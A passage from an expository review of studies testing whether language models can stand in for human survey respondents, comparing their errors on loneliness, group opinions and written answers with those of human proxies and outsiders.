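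Under this rule, proxies don't have to guess at inner states, but their answers may still disagree with self-reports. Proxies and self-reporters differed a great deal on eating and telephone use, though both would count as observable.

### Simulated loneliness in four countries

If language models are like human proxies, they should do worst on questions about inner states, private conduct and the experience of having a condition. Researchers have studied the experience of having a condition using personas of people with impaired vision. The tests that follow mostly concern inner states.

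Loneliness is a good test because people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than people aged 65 or over in the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey, although many people associate loneliness with old age. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared three models with 1,720 people from that survey in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The survey asked how often people lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated, and the three answers add up to a score from 3 to 9.

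The researchers used two methods. In the first, they told the model to answer as one person of a given country and age group. In the second, they asked it to estimate how scores were distributed in that group. The table gives the older group's average score minus the younger group's, so a negative number means that younger people are lonelier:

| Country | People | Mistral Small 4, simulated | DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulated | GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated | GPT-5.6 Terra, estimated |
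|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | 0.93 | −0.93 | −0.23 | −0.95 |
| Italy | −0.89 | 1.23 | −0.86 | 0.65 | −0.85 |
| Poland | −1.10 | 1.37 | −0.63 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | 0.03 | −0.74 | −0.47 | −0.69 |

Mistral's simulated respondents reversed the difference in three countries, and GPT-5.6 Terra's did so in two. Most of the error came from older people, whose loneliness both models overestimated by 0.6 to 2 points. The models' averages for younger people were off by no more than about half a point. The model of guessing predicts this when the profile contains almost nothing about the individual and the assumption about the group is wrong. Li, Rettinger and Beyer caution that their design cannot show whether a stereotype caused the error.

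DeepSeek's simulated respondents matched the direction of the difference in loneliness between the two age groups in every country, and nearly matched its size in France and Italy. But their answers showed less loneliness than real people's in both age groups, so the difference was accurate partly because two similar errors cancelled out.

Including the person's age in the prompt, rather than only the country, made Mistral's averages for the two age groups less accurate in all four countries and DeepSeek's more accurate in all four. In Poland, Mistral's average error rose from 0.55 to 1.24 points. Additional facts about a target can therefore make a proxy less accurate if they lead it to a wrong assumption.

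GPT-5.6 Terra's simulated difference in Sweden also depended on the exact wording of the introduction, ranging from −1.70 to 0.90 across three versions. Unlike human proxies, the models almost never left a question unanswered. The simulated respondents could choose "prefer not to say", but 8,911 of the study's 9,000 outputs were complete, valid answers.

### The two instructions as prompts

GPT-5.6 Terra's estimates of loneliness among older Italians differed greatly by method. Its simulated respondents averaged 5.98, while its direct estimate was 4.10, close to the real figure of 4.19. Direct estimation was also more accurate on the age difference for both Mistral and Terra in every country. Terra may have learned the survey's published results in training and used them only when asked about the group. But its weaker results for Poland and Sweden suggest that it was not simply reproducing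 memorized figures.

This only partly resembles the choice between the two proxy instructions. Both of the model's tasks concern what people would say about themselves, one from the person's position and the other from outside, whereas human proxies who give their own view judge how the person really is. One method also required three answers and the other seven probabilities, so the instruction may not be the only cause of the difference.

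A closer equivalent would give the model a description of a real person and ask, on the same scale, either how lonely that person is or how lonely they would say they are. If models behave like human proxies, answers to the second question should be closer to the person's self-report. The first question could be more useful where people tend to hide loneliness, but checking that would require evidence other than self-reports.

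### Preferences and feelings that models get right

Models can answer questions about inner states well when they start from an accurate assumption. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which life they would prefer in pairs of life stories. The stories differed in income, length of life, working conditions and other respects. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and its choices gave several of these features about the same weight as people's choices did.

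That is strong evidence that the model can predict what Americans typically prefer. But, as with the European profiles, always giving the typical answer is enough to match people more often than another person's answer would. If 70% of people prefer one story, always picking that story matches 70% of them, while two people chosen at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

The largest test of this kind, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, covers about 70,000 people in 74 countries. Eight models received each person's demographics and location, then answered questions in the local language about preferences such as patience, trust and willingness to take risks. Their answers agreed modestly with individuals' own answers and captured many of the differences by gender, age and cognitive ability.

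They did worse at comparing countries, the reverse of what Wang found with European survey data. How well they did was related to a country's economic development and digital infrastructure, but not to its population or number of internet users.

The within-country correlation between models and people also varied by preference. It was positive in almost every country for risk-taking and patience, but in only about half of the countries for trust, which is no better than chance. All three are inner states, so how easily others can observe them cannot explain the difference.

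### Questions about work and a rough test of observability

*Plausible but Not Valid* tested 37 models on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their performance, work engagement and attitudes to organisational change. Each model answered as 100 of these employees, using profiles with facts such as age, job level and sector.

The researchers also changed one fact at a time and asked the models again. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46, and nearly always in the right direction. Switching gender moved them by 0.06, and the real men and women did not differ significantly. The models' assumptions about managers were therefore about right, unlike those Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra seem to have made about older people's loneliness.

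The overall results were less impressive. On a score from 0 to 1 for similarity to the whole survey, the best model reached 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a statistical simulation that used the other 163 employees' answers and no language model, and 0.89 for the same 100 people's real answers. The models' answers also made engagement and its components look more alike than people's answers do, which would be a serious problem for a researcher who wanted to tell them apart.

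A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 47 standard models and 14 that return a probability for each answer option. The latest release did not score clearly higher than an earlier one in any of the ten product lines, and it scored clearly lower in five. But the follow-up also found that the score cannot distinguish the best models from real respondents in samples of 100. When it used only the 100 employees as the standard, other groups of 100 real employees averaged 0.79 and the best model reached 0.84.

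All 14 of the probability models were worse at predicting individuals' answers than the distribution of other employees' answers. Even a regression fitted to real answers improved on that distribution by only 1.0%, so the profiles contained very little information about how a particular person would answer.

The first audit also provides a rough test of observability. It compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's answers on each of the 68 questions. The fit was best for questions about organisational change, second best for those about performance, which mostly concern what people do, and worst for those about engagement, such as how absorbed people feel in their work. If observability were the deciding factor, the performance questions should have had the best fit. The engagement questions may have fit poorly because they were the only ones with a seven-point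 scale.

The researchers also checked whether the models' answers grouped into the same underlying themes as people's answers, which gave a different ranking. The questions about conduct did best on this measure. On performance, all 30 models with a usable result did better than chance, compared with 16 of 37 on attitudes to change.

The questionnaires differ in too many ways for either ranking to show the effect of observability alone. A proper test would use questions of similar length with the same answer scale, have people rate how visible each answer is to others, and check whether the models' errors increase as visibility falls. The Medicare questions would be a good starting point, because they cover abilities from seeing to managing money and the results for human proxies are already available.

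## Surveys of what outsiders believe about a group

People hold beliefs about whole groups as well as about their spouses and patients. For example, they have some idea of how many Republicans are rich or what most voters think about gun control. Surveys of these beliefs are the closest human equivalent to asking a language model what a community thinks. Researchers can also easily check the beliefs by surveying the group itself. Here, an insider is a member of the group and an outsider is someone who is not.

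### How wrong people are about other groups

Ahler and Sood (2018), in *The Parties in Our Heads*, asked Americans who supports each of the two main parties. On average, people thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was 6%. They thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when only 2% did. Supporters of both parties made these mistakes, but made larger ones about the other party.

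The errors seem to come from greatly exaggerating real associations, such as the one between being gay and voting Democratic. Many people overestimate small percentages of any kind, but Ahler and Sood concluded from experiments that neither trouble with numbers nor ignorance of how common these groups are in the country could account for the results.

The pattern extends well beyond American parties. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 79 papers on beliefs about other people's attitudes, behaviour and characteristics. Errors were widespread, but smaller when people judged their own group. People's own opinions were strongly associated with what they believed others thought, which looks like the projection found among couples. The errors fell mostly on one side of the truth, so averaging many guesses would not remove them.

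Politicians often misjudge public opinion, even though they have more reason than most people to know it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state politicians about opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians from both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off. Walgrave and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate Politicians*, found that elected representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland made large errors when estimating public opinion and were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens. The representatives also misjudged their own party's voters.

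Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians may be misled by who contacts them. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in the years of the study, so a legislator who judged the district by letters and calls would have thought it more conservative than it was. Language models may have a similar problem, because they learn about groups from text, and some people write far more than others.

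Some evidence suggests that models represent certain groups less accurately than others. *When Synthetic Users Fail* recounts a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that the opinions models express by default are closer to those of some demographic groups than others. Pew Research Center reports that AI estimates capture Republican viewpoints less well than Democratic ones. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. An imbalance in the training text could explain these results, but so could the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

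The politicians erred in a consistent direction, so someone who knew that legislators overestimate conservatism on eight issues could have corrected their estimates on the ninth. This may not work for models. Boelaert and colleagues found in *Machine Bias* (2025) that models' answers to World Values Survey questions vary too little and have a bias that changes from topic to topic, a result that *Probable but Not Valid* also cites. A correction based on questions about religion may therefore make the answers about immigration worse.

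### When asking about other people works

Questions about others can also produce better estimates than questions about oneself. Before the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections, Galesic and colleagues asked people how they and the people they knew would vote. Their paper, *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions* (2018), reports that answers about acquaintances predicted the results better than answers about people's own intentions, and also helped explain why some voters changed their minds at the last minute.

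Unlike the politicians, these respondents reported on people they knew, much as a household proxy does, and the researchers added up the answers. A sample of 1,000 people who each describe ten acquaintances covers up to 10,000 people, including some who would never talk to a pollster. The acquaintances are not a random sample, and sociable people are counted too often, but in these two elections the extra information outweighed the error it introduced.

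Hoch found the same contrast, with people predicting their own spouse's opinions fairly well and the average American's badly. People mostly know about those around them, and their knowledge becomes unreliable when they have to rely on a general picture of "voters" or "Democrats" instead of on people they know.

A language model has no acquaintances to report on. If it relies on a general impression of a group, it will probably exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the variety within them, as the people in Ahler and Sood's study did.

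### Two kinds of variation

These are separate predictions, and the research on models often runs them together. For groups of equal size, the variance of everyone's answers splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within the groups

The share of variance explained by group membership is the first part divided by the total. Suppose that two parties have equal numbers of supporters, and that opinions on some issue have a variance of 1. The parties' averages are 0.6 apart. With two equal groups, the variance of the averages is the square of half the distance between them, which is 0.09 here, so party explains 9% of the variance. Three invented models get this wrong in different ways:

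| Who answers | Distance between parties | Variance between | Variance within | Total variance | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 9% |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 50% |
| Model B | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 64% |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 50% |

Model A reproduces the distance between the parties exactly, but its Democrats nearly all agree with each other, and so do its Republicans. Model B overstates the distance. Model C understates it, yet party still explains far more of the variation in its answers than in people's, because its answers vary so little within each party.

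Some researchers say that models "flatten" groups, and others say that models caricature them. All three models in the table flatten groups by removing variety within them. All three also make party look too important, which is what studies of caricature usually measure. Only Model B exaggerates the distance between the parties, and only Model C flattens in a second sense, by making the parties more alike. Researchers have to report the distance between parties and the variance within them separately to tell the three models apart.

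The first tests of simulated respondents mainly showed a loss of variety. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee et al. had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those from a real survey, but the ratings varied less and produced different regression coefficients. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson similarly found a loss of variety within groups.

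The simulated Europeans in Suchecki and Florès's study were closest to Model B, because the profile explained more variance than it does among real people and left much less unexplained.

### How much identity explains in people and in models

*When Synthetic Users Fail*, published in July 2026, aimed to measure caricature directly. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Each model predicted a person's answers from their demographics. The researchers calculated how much of the variance each demographic characteristic explained in people's answers and in the models' answers.

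The largest differences involved politics. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in answers about whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home. In the models, they explained 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among people, but up to about 67% in a model. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, from very liberal to very conservative.

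This measure alone could not distinguish a Model A from a Model B, but the benchmark also compared the gaps between groups. For each question and characteristic, it calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. The most extreme example was a question about whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. The gap between education levels was less than 5 percentage points among real people and 74 among the model's simulated people.

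A company might use such answers to decide which group to advertise to. In half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones, Sonnet did not pick the group that really scored highest.

Some of this exaggeration probably comes from small samples. The human figures use the full surveys, with tens of thousands of people, while the models answered for only about 100 people per question, or about 14 in each of seven political categories. Even if 20% of every category gave an answer at the high end, so that there was no real gap, the highest and lowest categories in samples that small would typically differ by 20 points or more. Comparing the models with equally small samples of real people would show how much of the inflated gap is due to chance.

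Chance also affects the share of variance explained. On average, seven categories will appear to explain about 6% of the variance in 100 unrelated answers. That is small next to 60% or 67%, so the results for politics hold, but it matters more for the benchmark's overall figures, where the median excess over the human share across all characteristics on the American survey was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. The results by country are weaker still, since roughly 90 people per question were spread over 63 countries.

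The American figures also come from only three questions, about happiness, gender roles and banks, because the answers to the other seven have no natural order. A second measure that doesn't need ordered answers covered all ten questions. It also showed that demographics mattered more in the models than in people, though for Sonnet only 22 of 40 combinations of question and characteristic were statistically significant.

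The benchmark is convincing evidence about political identity, but much less convincing about identity in general. This fits the evidence from human respondents fairly well. Ahler and Sood's respondents also exaggerated associations that people hear about constantly, and there may be no strong popular belief about, for example, what people in different regions think of banks.

How well models predicted the typical answer depended on the survey. The benchmark compared them with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model matched it. On the international survey, the table was right about 39% of the time and the best model 27.7%. A model that can't predict the typical answer among Indonesians or Kenyans will also get individuals wrong, however much its answers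 vary.

Sonnet exaggerated the role of demographics more than the smaller Haiku did, which suggests that greater capability was not solving the problem. However, all four models are much less capable than the strongest current models.

### Accurate totals with inaccurate subgroups

Errors about subgroups can cancel out, so an accurate national total is weak evidence that a model understands the groups that make it up. Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people, has repeatedly found accurate totals alongside inaccurate subgroups. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated samples in the firm's first test came within four percentage points of the real totals on common political questions, but the average error for subgroups was 10 points, and it reached 30 points for the smallest ones. Morris's summary of that test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, instead gives an error of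 8 points for subgroups and 4 to 23 points for totals, depending on the model.

The human figures for small subgroups are uncertain too. A sample of 25 people has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 30-point difference doesn't mean the model was wrong by 30 points. The average difference across many subgroups is better evidence.

Role-played answers can also leave out minority answers entirely. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested several models on questions that let respondents tick every option that applies. The models answered as up to 500 people, each described by four facts, such as gender, age, region and education. In the three surveys with the fairest comparison, no simulated respondent chose the option in 66 of the 128 combinations of model and answer option.

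Some of these options are common among real people. In an American survey, 22.1% of respondents had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models produced nobody who had. When asked for the most important issues facing the country, 23% of Germans named immigration, but in two of three models no simulated German did. No model's respondents included anyone who had recently married, had a child or been a victim of crime. Smith describes the other side of this problem in Pew's tests, where nearly all simulated respondents gave certain answers.

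This follows if a model always gives the typical answer for a profile. Even in the group most likely to have visited an emergency room, most people haven't, so "no" is the best guess for every individual. Five hundred such guesses would include no emergency room visits. Removing the instruction to answer as a typical person would did not change the number of missing options, so the instruction was probably not the cause.

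Doudkin also tested whether models contain information about subgroups beyond the national percentages. Published tables might be in the training data, so the test used unpublished figures for three narrow groups, each defined by all four characteristics. Using the national percentages as the estimate for each group gives an average error of 7 points, and neither simulating respondents nor asking the model directly about the group did better.

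Three groups are too few to settle the matter. An exploratory analysis of 30 groups was slightly more encouraging. The models ranked the groups with some accuracy but got the levels wrong. Ahler and Sood's respondents also got the direction right but the size badly wrong.

### Stating percentages instead of role-playing members

To find out what Democrats think of a policy, a person would normally estimate a percentage rather than pretend to be 500 Democrats in turn. Researchers can ask a model for the same kind of estimate, and the results are usually better than when the model answers as individual respondents, as they were for GPT-5.6 Terra's estimates of loneliness.

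In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared three ways of getting a group's distribution of answers from a model. They asked the model to state the percentages, asked it to write out 30 answers from members of the group, and measured the probabilities it assigned to each answer option as its next word. Those probabilities determine what the model would say if it answered as a single member. The questions covered American politics and society, opinions in different countries, and how likely people were to read each of 235 books.

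Their measure of error adds up the differences between the real and estimated shares for every option and halves the total. If the real split is 50%, 30% and 20% and the estimate is 70%, 20% and 10%, the differences add up to 40 points, so the error is 0.20. These are some of the averages:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus, stated percentages | 0.226 |
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
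| GPT-4, 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Opus, 30 answers | 0.325 |
| Equal percentages for every option | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, next-word probabilities | 0.550 |

Stating percentages was the best method for every model tested. Part of its advantage over 30-answer sequences is that they can't represent a distribution exactly. Even 30 answers drawn at random from the real group would have an average error of 0.115.

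Next-word probabilities were less accurate than assuming that every option was equally popular, because they were concentrated on one or two options. An experiment by Meister and colleagues suggests that a lack of information isn't the cause. They gave models the probability that a biased coin comes up heads and prompted them to simulate a flip. The models could state the correct probability and write out a plausible series of flips, but the probability they assigned to "heads" as the next word didn't match the number in the prompt.

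Role-playing also produced a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers of books. When the models answered as Democrats, only 13% of their answers were "very unlikely to read", compared with 33% of real Democrats' answers, and 25% were "very likely", compared with 12%. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions greatly reduced the error.

Meister and colleagues gave people the same task of guessing how each group had answered the American questions and the book questions. People's average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 when it stated percentages, 0.237 for GPT-4 when it wrote out answers, and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 when it stated percentages. The better models of 2024 were slightly more accurate than people. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, since nobody would base social science on people's guesses about each other, and earlier research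 had found that Americans predict the other party's opinions poorly.

This comparison may slightly understate the models' usefulness. One person's guess is a low standard, but a model can make the same guess for thousands of questions and groups in minutes, which no person can. The comparison still suggests that the models of 2024 were more like the outsiders in Ahler and Sood's survey than the respondents who described their own friends.

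Newer models are also more accurate when they state percentages than when they simulate respondents. When Doudkin asked models directly what percentage of the population would choose each option, the average error was 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 points for simulated respondents who had to choose. Asking directly was more accurate in all nine comparisons.

Doudkin also had each simulated respondent give a probability for every option, then averaged the probabilities. After an adjustment for questions that limit the number of choices, the average error was 5.3 points, about the same as for the direct question. The main problem is therefore making each simulated respondent commit to an answer, which turns a 22% chance of having visited an emergency room into a "no", rather than the role-playing itself. *When Synthetic Users Fail* likewise found that asking for probabilities brought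 the overall spread of answers much closer to that of real people on both surveys.

A model that states percentages exaggerates disagreement within a group, though by much less than role-playing understates it. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three models' stated percentages with their next-word probabilities on the World Values Survey. On a measure of how evenly answers are spread over the options, real countries averaged 0.77. Next-word probabilities scored between 0.17 and 0.51, which is far too concentrated, and stated percentages scored between 0.83 and 0.87, which is too even.

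Vague estimates can score well. When one of the models, OLMo-3.1-32B, estimated percentages without being told a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers are spread nearly evenly over the options. A model with no information about a group will therefore appear to represent it well if the group's opinions are divided. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the model's estimates for that group score better than equal percentages for every option.

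Stating percentages didn't make the models better at identifying a country's most common answer either, and the improvement was almost entirely in the spread. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, the stated percentages got 0.77 to 0.81 and the next-word probabilities got 0.75 to 0.81.

When Liu and colleagues asked about a specific group, the two methods gave different top answers on 37% of questions. If a company tests a model by asking for percentages but sells simulated respondents, it is testing answers that its customers won't get. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions. Across six models and three sets of questions, the mixture raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the error against real opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. The stated percentages are therefore the better choice for someone who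 only wants to know what the group thinks.

For people who need simulated individuals, Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and then drawing the answers with an ordinary random number generator. The simulated sample will then include people who visited an emergency room again. But if the program draws the answer to each question separately, the simulated respondents, who were too consistent before, will be hardly consistent at all. For example, a person's views on abortion will be unrelated to that person's views on religion.

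## Written answers compared with those of insiders and outsiders

A model that gives the right percentages for a group may still write answers that are nothing like its members' answers. This matters for interviews and open-ended survey questions, which depend on people's own words, including the reasons they give. To find out whether a model writes like a member of a group or like an outsider imagining one, researchers need written answers from both members and outsiders.

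For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected written answers from 3,200 people in the United States. They chose 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. For each identity, 100 insiders answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member of the group would.

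GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, then wrote 100 answers per identity to each question. The researchers had instructed them to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America. The answers date from July and August 2023, so all four models are far behind current ones.

### The questions and the similarity measures

One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Two asked for political opinions on the topics where survey data showed the identity mattered most (for gender, for example, immigration and gun regulation). Three were about short messages, which people of different races judged for offensiveness and people of different genders reworded more positively. The last three tested only how varied the models' ideas were and had no human answers for comparison.

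Before comparing the answers, Wang and colleagues removed words that named the identity, so that "as a woman" could not make two answers look alike. They then used six measures of distance between the models' answers and each human group's:

- Two measures count shared words and two-word phrases. If two answers each contain 80 of these and share 40, they contain 120 different ones between them, so the overlap is a third and the distance is two thirds.
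- Two measures use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
- Two measures compare ratings on a five-point scale, such as how hard the answer makes life seem or how liberal the opinion is.

For words and embeddings, one measure is the average distance from a model's answer to all 100 human answers, and the other is the distance to the closest one. For ratings, one measure compares the averages and the other compares the whole distributions.

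### Results by group and question

With six measures and four models, there are 24 comparisons for each group on the question about life in America and 48 on the two political questions. The table shows how often the models were significantly closer to outsiders than to insiders:

| Group | What life is like | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 (75%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
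| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 (67%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |

On political opinions, the models were also closer to outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision who could not fully see the crowds at the border. Blind people can have opinions about immigration that have nothing to do with their sight, but an outsider who knows only that someone is blind may assume that blindness shapes all of that person's opinions.

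The difference disappeared when the task was to judge or reword messages. Identity had little effect on human or model answers in those tasks, so there was little to misrepresent. The result shows only that it may not matter much who answers, not that models can speak as insiders on such tasks.

On the other questions too, Wang and colleagues often found no significant difference between insiders' and outsiders' answers. They acknowledge that in those cases it may matter little which group a model's answers resemble more. The differences between insiders and outsiders were clearest for Black people and Black women, neither of which is in the table.

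The counts are also less conclusive than they look. The six measures all use the same answers, so they are not independent tests. Because a model's answers vary so little, even a tiny difference in distance can be statistically significant.

### Similar wording or similar opinions

One objection is that a model may express an insider's opinion in an outsider's words. Two people can use nearly the same words to argue for and against gun control, and even sentence embeddings may capture the topic better than the position. Only the two rating measures directly compare how hard life seems or how liberal an opinion is.

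The published totals give a minimum for the number of rating comparisons that favoured outsiders. Of the 24 comparisons about life in America, 16 use text and 8 use ratings. For White people, 23 of the 24 favoured outsiders, so even if all 16 text comparisons did, at least 7 of the 8 rating comparisons must have as well. The minimum is 2 for people with impaired vision and 0 for non-binary people.

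So wording alone can't explain the result for White people. For the racial groups, outsiders rated life as harder than insiders did, and the models exaggerated the difficulty even more than outsiders did. GPT-4 exaggerated it more for White men and women than for Black men and women.

On politics, 32 of the 48 comparisons use text, and no group's total is above 32, so all of these results could come from wording alone. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers were not much more liberal than those of insiders. A pollster who only wants to know a group's political views may have little to worry about, but a researcher who quotes the answers to explain why people hold those views would mislead readers.

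The ratings also have a weakness, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. If GPT-3.5 tends to give higher difficulty ratings than people would give the same text, the models will look closer to whichever human group reported more difficulty, which in the racial groups was the outsiders.

Variety within the human groups can distort the average distances as well. For embeddings, the relationship is

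average squared distance to a group = squared distance to the group's average answer + variance within the group

Suppose a model's answer is equally far from the average insider answer and the average outsider answer, with a squared distance of 0.4. If the variance is 0.6 among insiders and 0.4 among outsiders, the model's average squared distance from individual answers is 1.0 for insiders and 0.8 for outsiders, so the model appears closer to outsiders. Wang and colleagues compared the variety of the models' answers with that of insiders' but not outsiders', so it isn't clear how much this matters. If outsiders do give more uniform answers, models really do resemble them in that way, but this is different from sharing their beliefs.

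Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers about life in America and marked those that looked machine-written. For non-binary people, 6 of the 100 outsider answers and 2 of the 100 insider answers were marked. For women, 8 outsider answers and no insider answers were marked, and for men, 5 insider answers and no outsider answers. The researchers left these answers in. So few would hardly change an average distance, but they could strongly affect measures based on the closest human answer, because the closest match to a model's answer may well be one that another model wrote.

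### Why a model might write like an outsider

Wang and colleagues blame the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, such as "the Asian person", an outsider may well have written it. A model that learns which words appear with that phrase therefore learns partly from people outside the group.

The researchers suggest that this happens to different groups for different reasons. White Americans seldom mention being White because they see it as the norm, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are often discussed by others. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. A direct test would check who wrote the training texts that name each group.

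If the label is the problem, a name might work better, because people's names often appear next to what they have written. Wang and colleagues told the models to speak exactly like Darnell Pierre or Emily Miller, for example, instead of like a Black man or a White woman. Names often brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of insiders, but did not close the gap. There were exceptions, such as Llama 2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women, which fits the explanation poorly because the label "White person" had produced the most consistent resemblance to outsiders.

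The names may not account for all of the improvement, because the instruction changed along with the label, from speaking "from the perspective of" someone to speaking exactly like them. Names also can't help with the other two groups in the table, because nobody can tell from a name that a person is non-binary or has impaired vision.

### Attempts to restore variety

All four models gave less varied answers than insiders on nearly every measure. When asked about life as a non-binary person, they repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group used "they". One real participant identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they".

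Wang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At 1.4, up from the usual 1.0, GPT-4 began to write gibberish. Its answers then contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's did, but only because of the gibberish. They still varied less than people's answers on the other three measures of variety.

A researcher who only wants a wide range of ideas, for instance about how a new app could cause harm, doesn't need to assign the model a group identity. Invented characters with hobbies and pets gave the widest range in three of the four models, and star signs and personality types did well in the fourth. Part of the invented characters' apparent advantage came from models repeating details in the prompt.

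Later tests still find too little variety in models' answers. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment in which 929 Americans played attackers choosing between two targets. Participants estimated how likely it was that new security measures protected the first target, the second or both. They gave 340 different combinations of probabilities, while GPT-4.1, given the same participants' demographics, gave 19. Further training on about 30 real participants raised the model's total to between 244 and 374, far more than changing the temperature is likely to achieve.

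Language models describe some groups with less variety than others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models describe themselves as members of various groups. Self-descriptions by non-binary personas were among the least varied and used the most words that set the group apart from others, while those by male personas were among the most varied. The models also used languages other than English in up to 10.5% of texts for Hispanic personas, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. These results are consistent with the models caricaturing groups as an outsider would, but confirming this would require comparing their answers with those of both insiders and outsiders.

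### Ratings of groups and a survey of programmers

*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* suggests that models don't do well when the task is to report how people see a group. They should do well at this if they simply repeated what outsiders think. The paper, which Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups. Each group combined several characteristics, so nearly every rater was an outsider to nearly every group.

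The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. The researchers measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The gap was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which they took from the differences between traits in the human ratings.

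For disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status, every model also failed the study's test of equal fidelity, which requires the ratio between subgroups to be at least four fifths. The models' task was to rate groups, so the study doesn't show how they would write as members of those groups. But it suggests that calling some models "outsiders" is too generous, since they also misjudge what people in general think.

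In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) tested newer commercial models on insiders' own answers. They asked five models from late 2025, including ChatGPT and Claude, to generate the answers of 420 Silicon Valley programmers whom two of the researchers had already surveyed. The questions were closed-ended, so differences in how answers were worded can't explain the results. Most of the questions had apparently never appeared in an earlier survey, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers.

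The models did well on demographics, party balance and the widely shared view that technology both helps and harms democracy. But 74% of the real programmers said they would build a feature that restricts freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with roughly 30% of the simulated programmers. Political centrists were the least concerned about technology's effects among the real programmers, but the models portrayed them as the sensible middle.

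The paper contradicts itself on a third finding. It reports that 81% of programmers thought their chief executive's values influenced products and that no model's figure was above 50%, but it later says that every model's figure was 75% or more.

Miklian and colleagues admit that they too had expected most programmers to refuse unethical orders, so the models seem to have reproduced what well-informed outsiders believed. However, the researchers are only recalling what they expected, and a stronger test would have recorded outsiders' predictions before the survey. Focusing on surprising results also makes the models look worse, because those are the results that contradict what people expected.

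The models' answers were more like each other than like the programmers', so agreement among models from several companies is weak evidence that their answers are right. The researchers asked for hundreds of completed questionnaires in batches, without giving the models individual profiles, and told ChatGPT to follow likely answer patterns. They dropped DeepSeek from the analysis after it began repeating answers word for word. These results may not apply to simulated respondents built from detailed profiles.

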